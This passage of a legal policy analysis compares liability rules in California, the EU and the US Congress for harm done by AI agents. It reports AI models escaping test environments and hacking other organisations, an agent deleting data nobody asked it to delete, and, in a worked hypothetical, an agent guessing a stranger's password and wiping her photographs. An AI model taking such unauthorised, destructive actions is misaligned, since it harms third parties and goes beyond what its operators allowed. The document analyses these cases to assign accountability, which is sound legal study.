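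In *Operational Agency*, Mukherjee and Chang (2026) also propose that courts trace responsibility by mapping the links between people, companies and AI systems, then divide the blame among developers, deployers and users. Courts would use the system's pursuit of goals as a stand-in for intent, its ability to predict results for foresight, and its safety features for care. The article presents this as developing an alternative in their earlier work, so the two proposals don't flatly contradict each other. Still, if courts can divide blame this way, the failure to separate human from machine matters much less than the first article suggests.

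Of these stand-ins, safety features are the most useful, because people chose whether to include them. The pursuit of goals is a poor guide to anyone's intent. The oil-trading network pursued profit very effectively, but honest traders also pursue profit, and the network's methods don't show that the firm wanted decoys.

Mukherjee and Chang's no-fault schemes would be most useful where many companies' agents interact. If thirty firms' networks react to each other and the market crashes within a minute, each firm may have tested its own network properly, and mapping the connections may not show which firm to blame. A fund that all thirty paid into could compensate the people who lost money without anyone having to determine fault.

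## New liability rules in California, the European Union and the US Congress

A company sued over its agent's behaviour can argue that nobody could have predicted what the agent would do. This defence sometimes succeeds under ordinary negligence law, and legislators have started to limit it. California bars defendants from blaming the AI itself. The European Union (EU) has eased the burden of proof for people harmed by products too complicated for them to understand. In the US Congress, one bill would make developers liable for hacking that they should have guarded against, and a draft of another would make them liable no matter how careful they had been.

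### The US debate in 2026

In August, Stan (2026) reported in *When a rogue AI agent hacks a company, who is liable?* that models from OpenAI and Anthropic had escaped their test environments and broken into other organisations' systems.

The Trump administration has mostly responded by pointing to the courts. Eastland (2026) reports in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* that Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, and David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, think lawsuits under existing law would work better than new rules. Stanciuc reports that Bessent told Congress the best guarantee of safety is that "the creators are liable for what they build and generate". But it isn't clear that existing law makes creators liable.

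Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, warned that an agent might do something that would be a crime if a person did it, "and yet no one could be liable under current law". This could happen if an agent breaks into a computer that neither its deployer nor its developer wanted it to touch. The main hacking statute requires intent, and no person intended the break-in. A negligence claim is still possible, but it fails if both companies took reasonable care. Weil's warning is therefore strongest for criminal law and for accidents that reasonable care would not have prevented.

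Another law professor, Paul Ohm of Georgetown University, was more optimistic about civil claims at a Senate hearing on 30 September. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports that he praised the common law as flexible enough for new situations, but also urged Congress to adopt strict liability for AI developers. LawAI, a legal research institute, had earlier told senators that courts can decide only the cases in front of them and may be slow to respond. It thought existing law might penalise the wrong people and leave victims without compensation.

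Andrew Ferguson, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) chairman who objects to treating AI tools as independent actors, wants to use the agency's existing powers. According to Brinsa, he said that when AI companies had claimed a system escaped human control, audit trails later showed that it had followed someone's instructions. That description fits the PocketOS deletion poorly, because nobody had asked for the deletion. Ferguson also suggested that the FTC's authority over companies that fail to disclose data breaches could extend to AI developers.

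In his dissent over the AI writing service, Ferguson accepted that a provider could be liable if it knew, or had reason to know, that a customer would break the law with its product. He refuses to let a company blame its software, but he is not arguing for strict liability, because he would still consider what the company knew.

### A break-in that nobody ordered

To compare the rules, suppose a print shop uses an AI agent to collect photographs that its customers want printed. One customer's link doesn't work. The agent tries a storage device at a similar internet address, guesses the password and gets in. The device belongs to Ana, who has never dealt with the shop. The agent deletes her family photographs to make room for a temporary file, and a specialist charges her $6,000 to recover them.

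The shop had asked for nothing of the kind. The developer had tested the agent and never seen it break into a stranger's device.

### California's ban on blaming the AI

California's AB 316 took effect on 1 January 2026. It added *Civil Code section 1714.46*, which bars a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from arguing that the system "autonomously caused the harm". The rule covers the print shop, the developer and any company in between that altered the agent.

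AB 316 does not create a new right to sue, so Ana would rely on existing law. The most obvious basis is the general rule that people are responsible for injuries caused by their lack of "ordinary care or skill". A California Legislature analysis of the bill sets out this rule.

The section leaves defendants every other defence, including evidence about causation or foreseeability. They can also point to the comparative fault of other people or companies, according to the summary by AGORA, a database of AI laws. So the shop may not say that the agent, rather than the shop, broke into Ana's device. But it may argue that:

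- the device was already failing and would have lost the photographs anyway
- no reasonable shop would have expected an agent that collects pictures to harm a stranger's data
- the developer deserves most of the blame

Defendants in California can therefore still argue that nobody could have foreseen the harm. AB 316 bars them from arguing that the act was the AI's and not their own, a ban the law firm Baker Botts describes as "narrow but targeted". That argument was never very promising, and the tribunal in the Air Canada case called a similar one "remarkable".

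The distinction could be hard to maintain. In negligence law, a careless defendant may escape liability if an independent and unforeseeable event, such as a stranger's crime, came between the carelessness and the harm. The shop might argue that the agent's decision to guess a password was such an event. That is nearly the same as arguing that the agent caused the harm autonomously, but presented as evidence about causation, which the section allows. If courts accepted this argument, AB 316 would achieve very little. The better reading is that the agent's own choice can never count as such an event, although a criminal's hijacking of the agent might.

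The definition of artificial intelligence covers systems that infer from their input how to generate an output. This describes a trained network but probably not a written rule such as "order 100 units when stock falls below 20", so the ban may apply to black-box agents and not to the simplest clear-box ones. The difference matters little in practice, because a company that wrote such a rule could hardly claim that the program had acted on its own.

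Ana wins in California if she can show that the shop or the developer was careless. For example, the shop may have let the agent connect to any device on the internet, or the developer may have let it try passwords without asking anyone. If both were careless, she can generally collect the whole $6,000 from either, because California makes negligent defendants jointly liable for economic losses. If neither was careless, she pays the specialist herself.

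### The EU's revised Product Liability Directive

Under the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), Ana would have to show that the agent was defective, but not that anybody was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The directive replaces rules from 1985 and makes clear that software is a product. According to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*, member states must apply the directive from 9 December 2026, and it covers products that reach the market after that date.

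#### Who counts as a manufacturer

The directive places liability mainly on manufacturers, a term that includes any company that:

- develops a product, or has someone else design or make it
- puts its own name or trademark on a product
- develops a product for its own use
- substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, then supplies it or puts it into service

The maker of a defective component is liable alongside the maker of the whole product. If the print shop's agent is one company's tool running another company's language model, and a defect in the model made the tool unsafe, Ana can claim the full amount from either company. If a manufacturer is outside the EU, she can also claim against the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative. None of these companies can exclude its liability to her by contract.

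A shop that only uses an agent it bought is not a manufacturer, but it might become one if it retrains the agent in a way that changes the agent's risks. Otherwise, Ana's claim against the shop depends on national law, which usually requires fault. The European Commission proposed a separate directive to make fault-based claims over AI easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025.

#### What a court can presume

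Under the directive, Ana still starts with the burden of proving the defect, the damage and the link between them. But if she presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, the court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, such as the agent's logs and test results. If the developer refuses, the court presumes that the agent was defective.

A court also presumes a defect if the product breached mandatory safety rules meant to prevent this kind of damage, or if an obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the damage. Ana might need only the malfunction rule, since breaking into a stranger's device while collecting photographs looks like an obvious malfunction. Once she establishes a defect, the court presumes that it caused her loss if such defects typically cause that kind of loss.

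The presumption written with black boxes in mind has two conditions. Despite any disclosure, the claimant must face excessive difficulties in proving the defect or the causal link, particularly because of technical or scientific complexity. She must also show that the defect or the link is likely, and the court must then presume whichever she has shown to be likely. According to the directive's introductory recitals, machine learning is an example of complex technology, and a claimant should not have to explain how an AI system works to show that she faces these difficulties.

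A claimant cannot win just by showing that the system is complex. If Ana knew only that her photographs had vanished and that a nearby shop used an AI agent, she would lose. But if her device had recorded a connection from the agent a minute before the deletion, she would have a good case, even if no expert could explain why the agent had tried her address.

#### How a developer can answer

The developer can rebut any of these presumptions. It could dispute that the case is excessively difficult, show that a fault in Ana's device deleted the photographs, or prove that the agent was safe as supplied and that the shop had disabled a safeguard. But a developer that cannot explain its own agent will find it hard to prove that it was not defective. The company that built the opaque system therefore bears much of the risk that nobody can explain it, whereas in *Quoine* opacity could have helped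 a trading firm by leaving nobody with the relevant knowledge.

The directive allows a development-risk defence. A manufacturer escapes liability if it proves that, while the product was under its control, scientific and technical knowledge was not advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect. Courts judge this by the most advanced knowledge available, so a developer cannot rely on its own ignorance or lack of testing. Member states can exclude the defence in some circumstances.

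The defence would probably fail for Ana's developer. The defect is the agent's tendency to work around a failed login, not its visit to her particular device, and Anthropic had publicly described that tendency in its own models by 2026. Under the recitals, a manufacturer who designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes.

#### The losses it leaves out

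Only natural persons can claim compensation under the directive, and only for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property that they do not use exclusively for work, and the loss of data that they do not use professionally. The loss of Ana's photographs qualifies. If the agent had deleted the print shop's customer records instead, the shop would have no claim under the directive.

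That is a large gap for automated agents, because many of their mistakes cost businesses money. PocketOS's missing bookings, an unwanted order for 340 units and pumps that a manufacturer's agent sold for $40 would fall outside the directive. Moffatt's airfare would too, because the directive does not cover purely financial losses. Contract law and national negligence rules matter far more in these cases.

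### Two proposals in the US Congress

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on 1 October 2026. It deals only with hacking. Roll Call described Hawley's plan as making AI firms liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment. A Taiwanese news report, 葉 (2026), in *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (Chinese for "US senators push AI agent liability bill to prevent malicious automated attacks"), describes the tests in more detail. The bill would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US hacking law, and create both criminal and civil liability:

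- A deployer, whom the report calls an operator, would be liable if it knew that its agent would recklessly cause damage or loss by hacking.
- A developer would be liable if it failed to take reasonable measures against hacking, and knew or should have known that its agent was capable of it.

The test for developers is closer to negligence than to recklessness. It also greatly weakens the defense that nobody could have known, because a developer has to foresee only what its agent can do, not what it will do on a particular day. A company that sells an agent able to guess passwords can hardly deny knowing about that ability, but it can still argue that its safeguards were reasonable.

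This would considerably change the current hacking law, which allows private lawsuits, normally for losses of at least $5,000, but expressly excludes claims for negligent software design. A bill that bases developers' liability on their safeguards would have to override that exclusion.

葉 reports that Murphy said executives might even go to prison under the criminal penalties. Imprisoning someone for failing to notice a danger is harder to justify than making a company pay for a danger it should have noticed.

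Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct Act (CLAIM Act) on 7 October, according to Targeted News Service. Wu (2026) writes in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that the draft would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. Stanciuc explains that developers would be responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care.

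This is strict liability, which US law already applies to people who use explosives or keep wild animals. Ana would need to prove who had developed the agent and that it had caused her loss, but not how it worked or what anyone should have expected. Even thorough testing would not give the developer a defense. Ana might still need an expert to show that the agent caused the deletion, so the agent's opacity could still matter.

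A statute like this needs to define "developer" carefully, because the model and the tool around it often come from different companies. It also needs to address users who ask for the harm. If the shop had told the agent to break into Ana's device, it would be strange for the developer alone to pay.

Another draft bill, the Trump America AI Act, would require both developers and deployers to take care to prevent foreseeable harm, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026). This would leave developers more room to argue that a harm had not been foreseeable.

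### How Ana's claim would end

| Rule | Who may have to pay | What Ana must prove | Does it help that nobody could have known? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California with AB 316 | The shop, the developer or both | Carelessness, causation and loss | Yes, if this kind of harm was unforeseeable |
| EU directive | The developer, and the model's maker if the model was defective | Defect, causation and loss, with the help of presumptions | Only if the best available knowledge could not have revealed the defect |
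| Hawley–Murphy bill | The developer, or the shop if it knew enough | Against the developer: hacking damage, an ability it should have known of, and inadequate safeguards | Not if the developer should have known the agent could hack |
| CLAIM Act draft | The developer | That the developer's agent caused her loss | No |

If the shop and the developer had taken every reasonable precaution, Ana would lose in California and under the Hawley–Murphy bill. She would win under the CLAIM Act and probably under the EU directive, because an agent that breaks into strangers' devices is unsafe however carefully it was developed.

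The results would change if the developer had supplied a safe agent and the shop had carelessly removed its restrictions. California's rule would work well, because Ana could recover from the shop. The Hawley–Murphy bill might not cover a shop that had only been careless. The EU directive would help her only if the change was substantial enough to make the shop a manufacturer. The CLAIM Act would leave her with a claim against a company that had done little wrong.

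### Who should bear the cost

Making the deployer pay is attractive because the deployer chose to use the agent, benefits from it and decides what it can access. The deployer is also usually the easiest company for a victim to find. This approach fits the UN Model Law, which attributes an automated system's actions to the person who uses it.

But a deployer can do little about the model itself. Suppose 10,000 businesses use the same agent, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing an accident that costs a stranger $6,000. That makes about ten accidents and $60,000 of losses a year. The developer could prevent half of them by spending $20,000 a year on better training and tests. The businesses could prevent the other half by restricting their agents' access, at a cost of $1 each.

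Both precautions are worth taking, since each prevents $30,000 of losses. If only the deployers pay, each expects to lose $6 a year and has good reason to spend the $1. But no print shop would pay for a $20,000 change to another company's model, and few could tell which of two agents was safer. A deployer could try to recover its losses from the developer, but standard software contracts often prevent this. Another proposal, the U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act*, has a separate part on unconscionable limits of liability.

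Making the developer pay would give it a reason to spend the $20,000. The developer could also include the cost of the remaining accidents in the agent's price, spreading it among customers, which is fairer than leaving the whole loss with Ana. Factkeepers' *The Legal Standard of "Strict Liability" Could Help Rein in AI* (2026), republished from The Conversation, supports strict liability because it would move risk from society to the companies seeking vast revenues from AI. Some claims may reach developers without new legislation. PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026) reports that a court let discrimination claims proceed against the software company Workday, on the theory that its AI screening tool had acted as an agent of the employers using it.

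The main objection is that developers don't control how customers use their agents. If the developer pays for every accident, the shops in the example have no reason to spend even $1 on preventing one, unless their contracts with the developer require it and the developer checks that they comply. Developers have even less control over open-weight models, because users can run them on their own hardware and remove the safety limits. The EU directive excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity, but many companies release open-weight models as part of their business.

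Republican senators at Hawley's hearing were more worried about falling behind China. Strict liability would make agents more expensive to build, but it would not ban them. If an agent is profitable only because strangers pay for its accidents, its price leaves out part of its cost.

Making both the developer and the deployer liable gives each a reason to take precautions and improves Ana's chances of finding somebody who can pay. MultiState's *Who Pays When AI Causes Harm?* notes that some US states have proposed joint liability for developers and deployers, while others offer safe harbours to companies that follow recognised risk-management practices. A safe harbour brings back a version of the plea, because a company that followed the recommended steps can say that nobody should have expected more of it.

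Shared liability is expensive to divide. Four companies could easily spend more than $6,000 arguing about Ana's photographs, and a solvent company may have to pay an insolvent one's share. The AI LEAD Act would partly address this by letting a deployer ask to leave the case if the developer is available and solvent, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025). Deployers could still be liable for misuse or unauthorised modifications.

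For harm to strangers like Ana, it may be best to make the developer strictly liable but let it recover from a deployer that was careless. Ana would then have to prove only what the agent did. The companies, which have the logs, test results and contract that she lacks, would argue afterwards about who should have prevented it. The developer would still pay for accidents that nobody could reasonably have prevented. That is a burden on a small company, and lawmakers might have to require insurance or cap the amount. The argument is weaker when the victim is the deployer, because a business that buys an agent, unlike Ana, can limit its access and keep backups.
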